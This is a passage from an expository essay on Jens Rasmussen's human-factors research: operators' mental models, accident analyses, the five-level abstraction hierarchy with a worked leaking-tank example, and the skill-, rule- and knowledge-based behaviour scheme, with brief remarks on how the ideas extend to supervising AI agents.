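# Rasmussen's account of mental models, and how operators and AI systems represent each other

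## What a mental model is and why operators of automated machines need one

The operator in the control room of an automated plant has little to do for most of a shift. Automatic controllers hold temperatures, pressures and flows near their target values, while the operator watches the instruments and occasionally changes a target. Engineers call this work supervisory control. Automation runs a process, and a person monitors it, sets its goals and steps in when needed. Pilots do this on long flights, and so does someone who sets an AI agent to work and checks on it from time to time. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. In all these settings, the operator is the person who supervises the machine and acts on it.

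The operator waits until something happens that the designers did not foresee. No written procedure fits, so the operator has to work out what the plant is doing and improvise. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, studied this situation for much of his career. In *Man-machine communication in the light of accident record* (1969), he argued that a designer cannot analyse every relevant condition in advance and must sometimes rely on an intelligent operator to identify and correct the abnormal ones. Automation still requires a person, because automating the routine tasks creates new work of supervision and checking. Andersen, in *Human Factors Themes from the Legacy of Jens Rasmussen*, summarises the view by saying that the operator "completes the design" of the technical system and compensates for its shortcomings.

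Nobody can complete a design without knowing something about how the system works. Rasmussen (1974), in *The human data processor as a system component*, described the operator's task as turning observed data about the system's state into actions that suit the current goal. To do that, the operator needs a model of the system and a procedure for handling the data, and uses the two together to predict how the system will respond.

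### Rasmussen's definition

In a 1979 report, *On the Structure of Knowledge*, Rasmussen classified the forms that mental models take and described what they have in common. He defined a mental model as a person's internal representation of the constraints that determine how the things they can observe in a system depend on one another. He said people use it to predict how the system will respond, to find the cause of what it is doing, and to choose a change that will produce the state they want.

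A water tank illustrates the definition. Suppose an operator can read the inflow, the outflow and the water level. These readings cannot vary independently, because each second the level rises by the inflow minus the outflow, divided by the floor area of the tank. With 10 litres a second coming in, 8 going out and a floor of 4 square metres, the level should rise by about 3 centimetres a minute. An operator who understands this constraint can predict where the level will be in ten minutes. If the level falls instead, the operator knows that water is leaving by some other route or that one of the instruments is wrong. If the level has to come down, the operator can work out which valve to move and roughly how much.

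The model is distinct from the readings and from any rule for acting on them. Rasmussen (1976), in *Outlines of a Hybrid Model of the Process Plant Operator*, separated data (the state of the variables), a model (the structure that constrains how the data relate) and procedures (the rules that control the reasoning). An operator may run the tank for years on the rule "when the level falls, open the inlet". The rule works for ordinary drops in level, but if the tank is leaking, the added liquid leaks out too, and an operator who has only the rule cannot tell the two cases apart.

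An operator usually has several models of the same plant. In 1976 Rasmussen listed four types:

- physical models, which map where the sources of information are, as a floor plan or a scale model does;
- functional models, which add the laws that connect the readings, such as the balance of water in the tank;
- state models, which store consistent sets of readings for typical conditions such as "normal operation" or "power failure";
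- behavioural models, which store how familiar objects typically behave and guide quick, practised responses.

Rasmussen wrote in 1974 that which model an operator uses depends on the working conditions, the operator's training and experience, and how the operator understands the task. The models also differ in how much information they require and how much mental strain they impose. An operator may therefore have a good functional model and still deal with an emergency using a stored picture of normal operation.

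### Two other senses of the term

Psychologists use the term "mental model" differently. In Philip Johnson-Laird's theory of reasoning, set out in his 1983 book *Mental Models*, a mental model is a representation of a possible situation that a person constructs in order to draw a conclusion. For example, a person who is told that the cup is to the left of the plate and the plate is to the left of the knife imagines the arrangement and sees that the cup is to the left of the knife. The conclusion is valid if it holds in every arrangement that fits the premises. A person builds such a model for the inference at hand, whereas Rasmussen was concerned with what a person knows about one particular machine, often after years of running it, and whether that knowledge is in the right form for the task. The two accounts are compatible, but evidence about how people solve syllogisms does not show what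 a reactor operator believes about a cooling circuit.

In a 1983 chapter, *Some Observations on Mental Models*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman distinguished four things that can be confused: the system itself, the designer's concept of it, the user's mental model of it, and the researcher's account of that mental model. For the tank, these would be the steel and water, the engineer's equation, the operator's sense that the level "comes up about three centimetres a minute", and what a psychologist writes down after interviewing the operator. Any two of them can disagree. For example, an interview may miss knowledge that the operator uses every day, making the researcher's account wrong even though the operator's model is sound.

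### What has to represent what

Supervisory control involves at least three representations, which a designer has to distinguish. One is the operator's model of the process, such as the water, the reactor core or the aircraft in flight.

Another is the operator's model of the automation. If an automatic controller holds the tank's level constant, a small leak does not lower the level, because the controller opens the inlet valve to make up the loss. An operator who understands the tank but has forgotten the controller sees a steady level and concludes that all is well. Understanding both would lead the operator to check the valve position and see that the valve has gradually opened for no visible reason.

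The machine also contains a model of the operator. In conventional plants a designer puts it there, sometimes without thinking of it as a model. An alarm limit, for example, is based on an assumption about how fast a person will notice and act. Rasmussen wanted designers to make such assumptions openly, by planning the data processing of the person and the instruments as one system, with compatible models of both. In his 1974 report he used engineering analogies to sketch the person for this purpose, though he conceded that man is far more than a mechanistic data processor. A learned AI system can also acquire a model of its operator during training, without anyone having specified it. Rasmussen's work of this period concerned reactors, power stations and electronic instruments, so applying his scheme to learned AI systems extends it.

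One of these representations can be wrong while the others are right. The operator may know the process well but misread the automation, or may understand both but have a machine that presents information in a way that doesn't suit any real operator.

### The accident records

Rasmussen came to these questions from electronics. According to Andersen's outline of his career, he graduated from the Technical University of Denmark in 1950, joined the Danish Atomic Energy Commission's research establishment at Risø in 1956, and headed its Electronics Department from 1962 to 1987. *Cognitive engineering research at Risø from 1962–1979* (Vicente, 2001) reviews the department's influential studies, including operating experience with a prototype digital console in a research reactor, field studies of electronic troubleshooting and power plant control, and analyses of more than 645 reports of human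 error in the nuclear and aviation industries.

Designers of digital consoles had to decide what to show the operator. On a conventional control desk, the operator could take in the pattern of many meters at a glance or read any one of them exactly, and this arrangement had developed slowly alongside the plants. A computer display could replace this arrangement with almost any other. But Rasmussen observed in 1969 that designers had no explicit account of how operators diagnose faults, and so had no good basis for choosing what to put on the screen. Larger plants also forced them to consider extremely improbable failures, which occur too rarely for designers to improve an interface by trial and error.

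Rasmussen therefore reviewed 29 serious accidents that the journal *Nuclear Safety* had reported between 1959 and 1965. Fifteen happened at reactors, nine at chemical plants for radioactive or fissile material, and five in hot cells, the shielded enclosures in which people handle such material remotely. He was less interested in who started an accident than in why the operator had failed to correct it.

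Most of the accidents began during non-routine work such as first start-up, experiments or maintenance. Wrong human actions set off about three quarters of the accidents, but a simple accidental operation seemed to matter much in only three cases, presumably because designers had foreseen simple slips and guarded against them. Rasmussen judged that in nearly all the cases the operators could not identify the actual state of the system, but could have chosen and carried out a suitable action if they had known it.

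In the chemical plants, operators lost track of complicated arrangements of valves, tubes and vessels, and the accident followed at once. At reactors, a crew typically left the plant in an unsafe condition after repairs or calibration, and the operator at the console later failed to detect it because the display lacked the data or the operator did not believe it. In about a third of all cases, someone had departed from a prescribed procedure. Rasmussen did not attribute this to indiscipline alone, because procedures that guard against rare dangers are inefficient on ordinary days, and operators "improve" them at the expense of the safety margin. He thought better information should come before stricter administrative control, since operators are there partly because they can adapt.

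Twenty-nine cases are few, and Rasmussen said that he could extract only general aspects from them, by subjective judgement. Hindsight is also a problem, because a reviewer who knows how an accident ended can easily see what the operator ought to have recognised. Reactors tend to shut down automatically after a wrong action, which might keep simple slips out of the accident record. To test this explanation, Rasmussen also looked at about a hundred air accidents, where no such protection exists, and found that simple slips played only a small part there too. Most of the failures happened when the crew had to adjust procedures while weighing many parameters at once, typically while landing in bad weather with some references outside the window and others on the instruments.

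Rasmussen illustrated the operator's difficulty with a story from the psychologist Jerome Bruner. In 1795 the French astronomer Lalande, mapping the sky, found that a star had moved between two of his observations. He crossed out the first and put a question mark beside the second. The star was the planet Neptune, which astronomers identified only half a century later. Rasmussen thought Lalande was recording positions by a formal routine and not thinking about a physical system in which the movement would be significant. Operators do much the same when they dismiss an alarming but improbable reading as an instrument fault, although they are usually right.

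### Technicians thinking aloud

The accident reports showed where identification had failed, but not how people go about it. To find out, Rasmussen and A. Jensen studied electronic maintenance technicians at Risø, publishing the results in 1974 as *Mental Procedures in Real-Life Tasks*. The technicians had a reputation as efficient troubleshooters. They were qualified users of the instruments they repaired, though not specialists in finding faults in them, and they talked into a tape recorder as they worked. The instruments were oscilloscopes, television receivers and multichannel analysers, which sort and count electrical pulses. Rasmussen chose them because they resemble a plant in a small way. Each consists of cooperating subsystems and has a screen that gives some indication of the fault.

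Rasmussen reported on the first 30 cases in 1969, without saying how many technicians had taken part. According to his later summary, he and Jensen had analysed 40 of the recordings in detail by 1976.

The technicians used the picture on the screen to decide which subsystem to look at, and then mostly ignored it, even when it had features that would have pointed closely to the fault and they had mentioned those features aloud. Within the subsystem they went through a sequence of routine checks. They replaced vacuum tubes, which often fail, and then measured voltages and waveforms at one point after another, comparing each with its normal value. They seldom studied the symptoms and reasoned about the circuit to deduce which component had failed, though an engineer might expect them to. The mental model behind their search was a kind of map of the usual signal paths, marked with convenient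 measuring points and reference values, and it contained little of the physics of the circuit.

The method takes more measurements than deduction would, but it requires almost no difficult thinking because each check needs only a yes or no. The technicians used their standard method to find the fault even in cases that the researchers had designed with an obvious short cut. When taking a measurement was risky or unpleasant, however, they reasoned carefully from the system's structure and how it worked. The same people thus used quite different models for the same external task, depending on how hard it was to get information.

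Rasmussen warned that a repair technician and a plant operator have different goals, so these findings may not all apply to a control room. A technician wants to find the broken part, and can take another measurement if one proves useless. An operator may have to protect the plant before anyone knows the cause, and sees only the information that a designer selected beforehand. Operators probably share the technicians' attachment to familiar routines, since the accident reports contain the same pattern, but they may not follow the same sequence of checks.

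The study had consequences for both the design and the testing of displays. An engineer developing a circuit in the laboratory has no "normal" behaviour to compare it with and must reason from basic principles. Such engineers tend to design displays for people who reason the same way, so Rasmussen warned designers against fitting displays to their own mental models. Norman later named this gap between the designer's concept and the user's mental model. To test a computer-controlled display at DR-2, a research reactor at Risø, Rasmussen planned to let operators use each form of the display in ordinary operation until their habits had settled, and only then to try them on difficult faults, because a test on newcomers would have missed the habits that cause the trouble.

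Power-station operators were harder to study, because they hardly mentioned any reasoning in the recordings Rasmussen's group made during the start-up of thermal power stations. They rarely gave an instrument reading as a number or spoke of planning. They seemed to know what was going on and where to look, and described their thinking in detail only when a sub-task was unfamiliar. Rasmussen took this to mean that much of a skilled operator's model lies below conscious attention, as a "process feel" that may depend on incidental cues such as the click of a relay. Verbal reports alone are therefore a poor guide to what an experienced operator knows. Rasmussen acknowledged, though, that the operators might just have found it hard to keep talking for so long.

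### The order of the tasks

In 1976 Rasmussen wrote that the problem in process plants is typically whether operators will perform a task under the actual working conditions, rather than whether they can. So teaching operators how the plant works is only part of the designer's job.

A designer starts by describing the system, which Rasmussen eventually did at five levels, from its physical form to its purpose. Anyone judging whether an operator's model is right needs this description. The designer then predicts whether, in the situations that matter, the operator will act by practised skill, by stored rule, or by reasoning from a mental model. The designer uses both the description and the prediction to design the display. If the automation acts on its own, someone must also check that the operator's model of it is good enough to predict what it will do.

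A learned AI system is harder to describe than a machine engineers designed part by part, because training produced its internal workings. Its designers have to choose a level of description, measure what people believe about the system (by asking them or having them predict what it will do), and find out how it represents its operator. They can then decide who should oversee an AI agent, what that person needs to see, and when they must be able to step in.

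## Describing a system at five levels, from physical form to purpose

A mechanic describes a cooling pump as an impeller on a shaft, an operator describes it as a way to keep water moving, and a plant manager may think of it only as something the operating licence requires. All three descriptions are correct. In his 1979 report, Rasmussen arranged such descriptions of a system into five levels, called the abstraction hierarchy, which run from the physical object up to the purpose it serves.

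The levels follow from Rasmussen's definition of a mental model as a representation of constraints. Each level describes a different kind of constraint on the same physical world, such as where things are, how a component works or which quantities have to balance. Rasmussen, Pejtersen and Schmidt (1990), in *Taxonomy for Cognitive Work Analysis*, stressed that the levels are conventions rather than part of nature. People adopt them to put the facts in the form that a particular decision needs.

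### The five levels

Different writers use different names for the levels. The table gives, in order, the terms from *Coping with complexity* (Rasmussen and Lind, 1981), the 1990 report, and *Work Domain Analysis* (Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan, 2005). Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan applied the method to Australian defence projects.

| 1981 | 1990 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Purposes and constraints | Functional purposes |
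| Abstract function | Abstract functions | Values and priority measures |
| Generalised function | General functions | Purpose-related functions |
| Physical function | Physical processes and activities | Object-related processes |
| Physical form | Physical form and configuration | Physical objects |

A description of physical form, such as a site plan or parts drawing, records the shape, size, material and location of things. People need it to find their way around and recognise objects, but it seldom determines by itself what they look for. In an example from Rasmussen and colleagues, someone looking for a cup normally wants anything good to drink from, whatever its shape or colour. People search by appearance only when they want a particular object, such as "the jug, bought in Mannheim".

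Physical function is how a particular component works, in mechanical, electrical or chemical terms. A centrifugal pump moves liquid along the pipe by throwing it outwards with a spinning impeller, while a piston pump pushes it out of a cavity. The two pumps require different handling, so people need a model of this kind to run a component within its limits, predict how it will respond or repair it.

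At the level of generalised function, both machines are pumps, described by their capacity, the pressure they can work against and the power they use. Other standard functions at this level include heating, cooling and feedback control. Thinking at this level allows people to coordinate functions without considering the underlying physics, and to replace one piece of equipment with another. Someone who thinks only about impellers could easily miss a possible replacement. In the 1990 report's example, an operator who has no cooling pumps left may still be able to circulate water from a fire hydrant.

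Abstract function leaves out even the standard functions and follows quantities through the system. In a plant these are mass, energy and information, and in an organisation they also include money and people. These quantities obey accounting rules. Mass and energy do so by a law of nature, and money and the number of people by human convention, since, as Rasmussen and colleagues put it, "you do not kill people or burn money". The shared rules let people weigh one function against another even when the two have little else in common. In Rasmussen and Lind's power station example, the top-level model shows energy arriving with the fuel and dividing between the electric grid and the surroundings. A meter can read a liquid flow directly, but a person or a computer has to calculate an energy flow from several measurements.

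Functional purpose describes what the system is for in terms of the outside world, and the limits that world imposes on it. A power station has to meet its customers' immediate demand at a competitive price, earn an acceptable return on investment, and comply with safety and pollution laws. The 1990 report adds that seeking a better return can create side goals, such as heating nearby houses or using the waste heat to breed salmon. An engineer could not deduce these goals from the station's equipment.

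### Causes and reasons

Moving up a level removes detail but also adds information. Someone who examines only an impeller will not discover that the pump is there to cool a reactor, or that two other pumps can do its job. Rasmussen and Lind held that each step up adds the principles by which the parts work together, and that in a man-made system these principles come from its purpose.

Rasmussen and colleagues call the relation between the levels a many-to-many mapping. Several kinds of pump can circulate the cooling water, and a single pump may cool a reactor on one day and help fight a fire on another. Choosing a pump for one job also has effects elsewhere, because it makes noise, needs maintenance, draws power and is no longer free for other jobs. They argued that the work requires human decisions only because of this many-to-many mapping, since there would be nothing to choose if every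 purpose had exactly one means.

Causes of malfunction start in the physical parts and spread up through the hierarchy, while reasons for proper function start from the purpose and work down. Physics describes a seized pump as completely as a working one, and nothing in that description shows that either is faulty. To call the pump faulty, one has to know what it ought to be doing, which comes from the level above. Rasmussen and Lind took this distinction from the philosopher Michael Polanyi's *Personal Knowledge* (1958).

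Suppose a bearing loses its oil. The metal surfaces touch, the shaft seizes, the pump stops, less heat leaves the reactor, and the plant can no longer run safely at full power. Each step causes and explains the one above it. Reasons run from the top level down. The plant must run safely, so heat must leave the reactor, so water must circulate, so the shaft must turn freely, so the bearing needs oil.

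An operator's task begins with a mismatch between what should be happening and what is. Rasmussen and Lind pointed out that this mismatch exists at every level, so the operator has to choose which level to work at. In *A Model of Human Decision Making in Complex Systems* (1982), they matched levels to tasks. An operator who wants to compensate for a disturbance in production should identify it in the flows of mass and energy, whereas someone who has to repair or replace the faulty part must identify that part physically. Rasmussen and Lind admitted that this advice is circular, because the right level depends on the goal, and the goal depends on what has gone wrong, which the operator doesn't yet know.

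Their solution was to search from the top level, purpose, down to physical form. The operator first judges the consequences for safety and production, and decides whether to move the plant to a safer state such as standby or shutdown. The operator then considers whether other equipment can take over the lost function, and looks for the faulty component last. This order deals with the most urgent matters first and narrows the search at each step. Early warnings still have to come from the bottom level, because faults begin there.

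Rasmussen and Lind contrasted this with the conventional alarm system, which signals each abnormal reading separately and leaves the operator to work out what the pattern means. There are too many possible patterns to list in advance. The designer knows what each subsystem is for and what state it should be in, but a conventional alarm panel doesn't include that information.

### Parts and wholes

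Abstraction is different from aggregation, though the two are easy to confuse. Aggregation groups parts into larger wholes, so that bolts and seals make up a pump, pumps and pipes make up a cooling system, and cooling systems and boilers make up a plant. Abstraction changes the kind of description, such as from physical form to purpose. A site plan describes the physical form of a whole plant, and even a single bolt can be described by its purpose, such as keeping a joint tight. Rasmussen and Lind regarded abstraction and aggregation as independent in principle, though people usually change both together. They tend to think about whole plants in terms of production and about single components in terms of metal and location.

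The five levels and the sizes of unit, from plant to part, form the two sides of a grid that followers of Rasmussen call the abstraction-decomposition space. It is the main tool of work domain analysis, which describes a real workplace using these levels and units. Analysts don't have to fill every cell, and Naikar and colleagues made choosing which ones to fill a separate task in their procedure.

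The best way to group the parts depends on the plant. Rasmussen and Lind used the start-up sequence as a guide. Operators bring several units into stable operation separately, open valves or close switches to join them into a larger unit, and then adjust the whole. A group of components that can run on its own during start-up makes a natural unit in the description, and also a natural one to isolate in an emergency.

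According to Rasmussen, people cope with complexity partly through aggregation and abstraction. He and Lind doubted that a physical system has any complexity of its own. A simple object becomes complex under a microscope, so counting the things an operator must consider measures the complexity of a representation, not of the system itself. Old control rooms had one indicator for each sensor, which kept operators at the finest level of detail that any task could require. Operators could make the problem smaller by treating many parts as one (aggregation) or by describing the system in terms that make fewer facts relevant (abstraction).

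Another way is to turn the problem into one that already has a solution. Someone adding on an abacus does this by representing the numbers as beads and sliding them along. The abstraction hierarchy helps people find such solutions. At the level of physical function, what someone has learned about one centrifugal pump applies to other centrifugal pumps, whatever they are for. Near the top, what someone has learned about one system applies to others with a similar purpose, even if the equipment is quite different.

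### Equations and stories

In 1979 Rasmussen drew a second distinction, independent of the levels. Some models consist of variables and the relations between them, like an engineer's equations, while others consist of objects with properties and the events that happen to them. For a tank of water, the first kind of model is the balance of inflow, outflow and contents. The second kind is a sequence of events in which someone opens the inlet valve, more water comes in and the water level rises.

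People without pencil or computer mostly reason with stories. Rasmussen and Lind gave two reasons for this. First, a person in an unfamiliar situation can consider only a very limited number of items at once, while a set of equations may require all its variables together. Second, everyday language lets people treat a large set of physical variables as a single object in a named state. "The pump is running" stands for a great many pressures, speeds and currents, and a person can infer the next event from it without any arithmetic. To save effort, operators also judge a reading by how far it departs from normal, and skilled operators usually look only for signs that would confirm or refute what they already expect.

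The drawback is that a story gives the direction of a change but often loses the amount. "More water is coming in than going out, so the level is rising" is true whether the tank gains two kilograms a second or one. In a feedback loop, where each variable affects the other, the storyteller also has to choose a starting point, because the physics does not supply one. A designer therefore cannot assume that operators will combine readings as an equation does, even if they learned the equation in training.

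### Building the hierarchy for a real system

An analyst should settle what the description is for and what limits the project before starting to write it. These are the first two of the nine steps in Naikar and colleagues' procedure. The purpose matters because a hierarchy for training pilots may need different detail from one for comparing bids for an aircraft. Most of the advice below on the core of the work comes from the 1990 report.

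1. Set the boundary. Write down who does the work, what the work is, what equipment they use and whom they serve. Everything else belongs to the environment. An inventory of equipment, buildings and people supplies most of the level of physical form.
2. State the purposes and the constraints, in terms of the environment. For a hospital, the purposes include curing patients, research and teaching, and the constraints include budgets, worker protection rules and union agreements.
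3. Ask "why" to move up and "how" to move down. The answer to "why does this pump run?" belongs one level above the pump's function, and the answers to "how else could we circulate water?" belong one level below the function of circulation.
4. Check the links. Every item below the top should serve something above it, and every function should have at least one means below it.

Rasmussen and colleagues recommended loosely structured interviews with people at every level of the organisation. The analyst first sketches the hierarchy from general knowledge and technical books, to learn the vocabulary, and then asks each person what they do in a day, why it matters and how else they could do it. The question about alternatives is important because the analyst is trying to map everything the system could do, including arrangements that nobody uses now but that an unforeseen fault may require.

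Rasmussen and Lind offered a more exact test for the links between levels. They found that a process generally supports the level above in one of a few ways. It may carry out part of the higher function, as flowing water carries heat. It may also supply energy or material, or keep some condition within limits, as lubrication does for a pump. An analyst who cannot say which of these a link represents probably has the link wrong. For example, the steam-generating system in their power station depends on the feedwater system. Without feedwater, the boiler is still physically there, but it no longer exists as a system for transporting energy.

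Equipment with no "why" is worth rechecking, because it may serve a purpose that the analyst missed or it may be obsolete. The 1990 report compares work analysis to reverse engineering, because the analyst takes the existing arrangement apart and asks why each element is there, including what the report calls "procedures turned rituals". If a function has only one "how", the operator will have no substitute when that equipment fails.

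Building the grid usually takes more than one pass. In Naikar and colleagues' procedure, the analyst builds it three times, using field observation, interviews and walkthroughs to revise it, and then validates it.

### A tank that fills too slowly

This invented example illustrates the levels. A factory keeps water in a tank that feeds its boiler. The tank has a floor area of 4 square metres and contains 12,000 kilograms of water, to a depth of 3 metres. Its purpose is to supply the boiler for at least 20 minutes if the mains fail. The system boundary includes the tank and its pipes, valves and instruments. The mains and the boiler are part of the environment. No automatic controller regulates the water level.

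The tank's inlet meter reads 10 kilograms a second and its outlet meter reads 8. The level is rising by 1.5 centimetres a minute, which, given the tank's floor area, means the tank is gaining 1 kilogram of water a second. All three readings are within their normal ranges, so no alarm sounds. The readings also make sense qualitatively, since more water is coming in than going out and the level is rising.

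The fault appears only at the level of abstract function. Mass cannot vanish, so the growth in the contents must equal the inflow minus everything that leaves:

growth = inflow − metered outflow − unknown loss

1 = 10 − 8 − unknown loss

The unknown loss is 1 kilogram a second. An operator who compares each reading with its usual value will miss it, because it shows up only when the three readings are compared with each other.

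Before looking for the cause, the operator goes up a level to see how much the loss of water matters. If the mains failed now, the boiler would draw 8 kilograms a second and the loss would take another 1, so the water would last about 22 minutes instead of 25. The tank still meets its purpose. The loss could grow to 2 kilograms a second, which would cut the reserve to exactly 20 minutes, before the operator had to take stronger measures. The operator has reason to act now, because the factory is losing 3.6 tonnes of treated water an hour, but does not need to shut the boiler down.

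The mass balance does not show whether the cause is a leak or a faulty instrument. The inlet meter might be reading 1 too high, the outlet meter might be reading 1 too low, or the level gauge might be wrong. To find out, the operator feeds the boiler from a standby tank for a few minutes and closes both the inlet and the outlet. With no flow through either meter, a sound tank should hold its level. The level falls by 1.5 centimetres a minute, so water is escaping.

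The next step, at the level of generalised function, is to work out how the water is leaving the tank. It can be delivered to the boiler, overflow, evaporate or run out through the drain. Delivery has stopped, and the surface is well below the overflow pipe. Evaporating a kilogram of water every second would take more than two megawatts of heat, which nothing here supplies. The dry floor around the tank suggests that it hasn't cracked, so the water is probably leaving through the drain.

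The drain valve's handle is in the shut position. At the level of physical function, a shut valve stops the flow by pressing a disc against a ring-shaped seat, which works only if the two surfaces meet all the way round. The operator uses the site drawing to find the valve under the tank and hears water running in the pipe beyond it, which leads straight to a sewer. A mechanic takes the valve apart and finds that grit has scored a groove across the seat.

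| Level | What should be the case | What is the case |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Water for the boiler for at least 20 minutes | Reserve down from 25 minutes to 22 |
| Abstract function | All water entering stays in the tank or goes to the boiler | 1 kg/s unaccounted for |
| Generalised function | Draining only for maintenance | Draining all the time |
| Physical function | Disc seals against seat | Water passes between them |
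| Physical form | Smooth seat | Groove across the seat |

Reading the middle column downwards gives the reasons the seat has to be smooth, and reading the last column upwards gives the causes of the shorter reserve. The operator looked for the fault in the opposite direction from the way it had spread.

A map of the usual checking points, like the one the Risø technicians used, might also have led to the valve, and might have done so faster if drain valves in this factory often leak. But the technicians already knew their instrument was faulty when they started, whereas here the mass balance gave the first evidence of a fault.

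### Criticisms of the scheme

Rasmussen derived the levels from work on electronic data-processing systems, and in 1979 he warned that some of them might not matter for other systems. The levels are clearly distinct in a computer, where the same program can run on different circuits and a voltage has no meaning for someone who doesn't know the code. In a garden gate, how the hinge works and what it does in general are almost the same thing, so an analyst who insists on five levels will end up padding some of them.

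In 1982 Rasmussen and Lind reported, from studies of incident reports and of operators at work, that control-room operators base decisions on different levels depending on what they think the system needs. The evidence has limits, which they partly acknowledged. Operators thinking aloud had revealed little of their reasoning, so the recordings yielded mainly typical statements of what an operator knew at successive points in a decision. This evidence supports the claim that people shift between kinds of description, but it does not establish that there are exactly five levels or that an operator's own model is arranged in this order. A designer can still use the hierarchy to describe the plant.

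The most thorough criticism comes from Morten Lind, who wrote both papers with Rasmussen. In *Making Sense of the Abstraction Hierarchy in the Power Plant Domain* (2003), he worked through examples from power stations and concluded that Rasmussen had defined the levels and the relations between them too vaguely. Lind wanted analysts to stop using a fixed number of levels and pay more attention to how they identify them.

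The two men's earlier work partly supports this. Their 1981 chart lists control loops under generalised function, but the flow models in the same paper often show the effects of automatic control as conditions on a flow of mass or energy, which the chart would place under abstract function. Their model of the power station describes all three of its levels in terms of flows. An analyst who moves from the plant's energy balance to the feedwater that supports it has gone from "what" to "how" while still describing the plant in terms of abstract function. A single link can also mean that one process carries out another, supplies it or keeps it within limits, and these relations fail in different ways.

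The vagueness is greater outside process plants. In the 1990 report's table for a hospital, the level that holds mass and energy in a power station holds the probability of a cure, the cost of treatments and the relevance of cases to research. Because mass is conserved, the tank's operator could treat the missing kilogram as proof of a leak or a bad reading. A hospital analyst has no comparable proof at that level, because the hospital's priorities are set by policy, and a mismatch between them and what the staff do may show that the policy is wrong.

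Rasmussen and his colleagues had a partial answer, which was that if the levels are human conventions, an analyst may adjust them to the system, and there is no point in disputing which set is true. But this leaves the analyst without a rule for deciding when an adjustment is a good one. Lind acknowledged a drawback to his own remedy, since any attempt to make the meanings more precise will reduce the range of workplaces that the hierarchy can describe. The flow models that he and Rasmussen used in the early 1980s illustrate this trade-off. They consist of a few defined elements, such as storage, transport and barrier, so they leave much less room for interpretation. They suit plants that move mass and energy, but would be of little help with the public opinion and union agreements in the hospital table.

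Naikar and colleagues responded by making the method explicit, so that others could learn it and test parts of it. They wrote that generally only people who had helped develop the analysis, or who could learn it from an expert, were able to apply it, and that many analysts seemed to define the levels differently. The main textbooks differ too. Vicente wanted such a model to leave out activities, whereas many examples in a 1994 book by Rasmussen, Pejtersen and Goodstein appear to include them. In Naikar and colleagues' procedure, analysts define the levels as part of their first pass at the grid, which partly meets Lind's demand.

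If the definitions vary, two analysts may describe one system differently. Burns, Bisantz and Roth (2004), in *Lessons From a Comparison of Work Domain Models*, compared independently built models of two command-and-control settings. *Validating Methods in Cognitive Engineering* includes a comparison of this kind for two similar naval combat vessels, which the researchers had modelled over about the same period. The models were similar in scope and content, as one would expect from a reliable method. They differed in whether one model or several covered the ship, the sea and the other vessels, and in whether the ship's sensors were included. They also differed in how they described abstract functions and constraints, which is where one would expect problems if Lind's complaint is right.

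The choice about sensors affects diagnosis. If the factory's analyst had left the meters out of the tank's hierarchy, the possible explanations for the missing water would not have included an inlet meter that reads too high.

Neither comparison had two people model the same system, so differences between the ships or the settings may account for some of the disagreement, and the agreement may not hold for less similar systems. A design team can run a stricter test by having two analysts separately build a hierarchy for one system, then use their own hierarchies to trace the same few faults. If the analysts put a function on different levels but trace a fault to the same valve, the difference does little harm. If one hierarchy has no path to the valve, it lacks something an operator will need.

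## Working out whether an operator will act by skill, rule or knowledge

A five-level description of the leaking drain valve helps only an operator who stops to think about how the tank works. In most of their work, operators instead turn a valve out of habit or follow a procedure they know by heart, and usually they are right to. A designer therefore has to predict, for each situation that matters, whether the operator will act from habit, from a rule or from an understanding of the plant. In 1983 Rasmussen set out a scheme for this that engineers still use. He called the three kinds of behaviour skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based.

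### What controls the behaviour

Skill-based behaviour starts with an intention, such as picking up a glass, and then runs without conscious control. The senses are too slow to correct each part of a fast movement, so the body has to produce the movement as a whole from a stored pattern. Rasmussen cited experiments in which people followed a target swinging back and forth. They corrected their errors one at a time while it moved slowly, but began to reproduce the whole pattern of its motion once it completed a swing every one or two seconds.

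At the skill level, a person's model of the environment is a kind of moving map of where things are and how they respond, which the senses keep up to date. People cannot explain how they control their movements or what information guides them. They can still consciously adjust a skill in general terms, as when a cyclist notices the road is slippery and decides to take care.

In rule-based behaviour, a person combines skilled acts in the order set by a stored rule. People learn these rules from experience, colleagues or written procedures, and sometimes work them out in advance. They can usually state the rule if asked, but may never state the goal because the situation prompts the rule. Their knowledge of the environment is contained in the rules that have worked before, and Rasmussen compared the development of these rules to the survival of the fittest. For example, an operator who always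 starts a centrifugal pump with its outlet valve shut may not know that this reduces the load on the motor.

When no rule fits, behaviour has to become knowledge-based. The person states the goal, thinks of possible plans and tests them, either by trial and error on the plant or in thought. Testing in thought requires a mental model of how the system works. The term "knowledge-based" is a little misleading, since skills and rules also contain knowledge, but here the person reasons with it. This reasoning takes a lot of attention, so people prefer a chain of simple steps and seldom go back to try a different line of thought.

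Most work combines skill, rules and knowledge. An operator starting up a boiler may adjust a valve by feel while following the start-up procedure and wondering why one temperature is rising slowly. Thinking about the temperature may lead the operator to stop following the procedure, even though the valve adjustment is going well.

The boundaries also move with training. A learner thinks about each step, later follows rules, and eventually stops noticing them. Hollnagel, Pedersen and Rasmussen (1981) pointed out in *Notes on human performance analysis* that the same activity may need careful planning by one person and be routine for another. A designer therefore can't label a task "rule-based" without saying who will do it. An unusual disturbance can also force an expert back to reasoning about a task that normally takes no thought.

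### One flowmeter, three kinds of information

People use information differently in the three kinds of behaviour. Rasmussen called a reading a signal when a person tracks it as a continuous quantity, a sign when it cues a stored action, and a symbol when the person reasons with it. He illustrated this with a flowmeter and a valve on the same pipe.

An operator who wants a steady flow watches the needle and keeps adjusting the valve to hold the needle at the target. Here the needle's distance from the target is a signal, because the operator responds to it directly, without having to think about what it means.

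The same needle can serve as a sign. When the valve is open, a needle at the target means the flow is fine, and a needle away from it means the operator should adjust the flow. When the valve is closed, the needle should rest at its no-flow position. If it stands higher, the operator should recalibrate the meter. The operator can follow these rules without knowing how the meter works or where the pipe goes.

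If the operator recalibrates the meter and the needle still shows a flow through a closed valve, the rule no longer helps. The operator has to treat the reading as a symbol that represents water flowing in a pipe, and work out what could cause that flow. In Rasmussen's example, the operator begins to suspect a leak.

The dial is the same in each of these uses. Rasmussen held that the difference generally lies in the person's intentions and expectations, not in the form of the display. Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan*, a software engineer's blog post, gives the height of mercury in a thermometer as an example of a signal, a red traffic light as a sign, and a computer's error log as a symbol. These are typical uses, but a nurse may treat a temperature above a certain line as a sign to call a doctor, and a support engineer may recognise one familiar line in a log and restart the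 server without reading the rest. A designer therefore generally can't tell from the screen alone whether an operator will treat part of it as a signal, a sign or a symbol.

### The testimony from Three Mile Island

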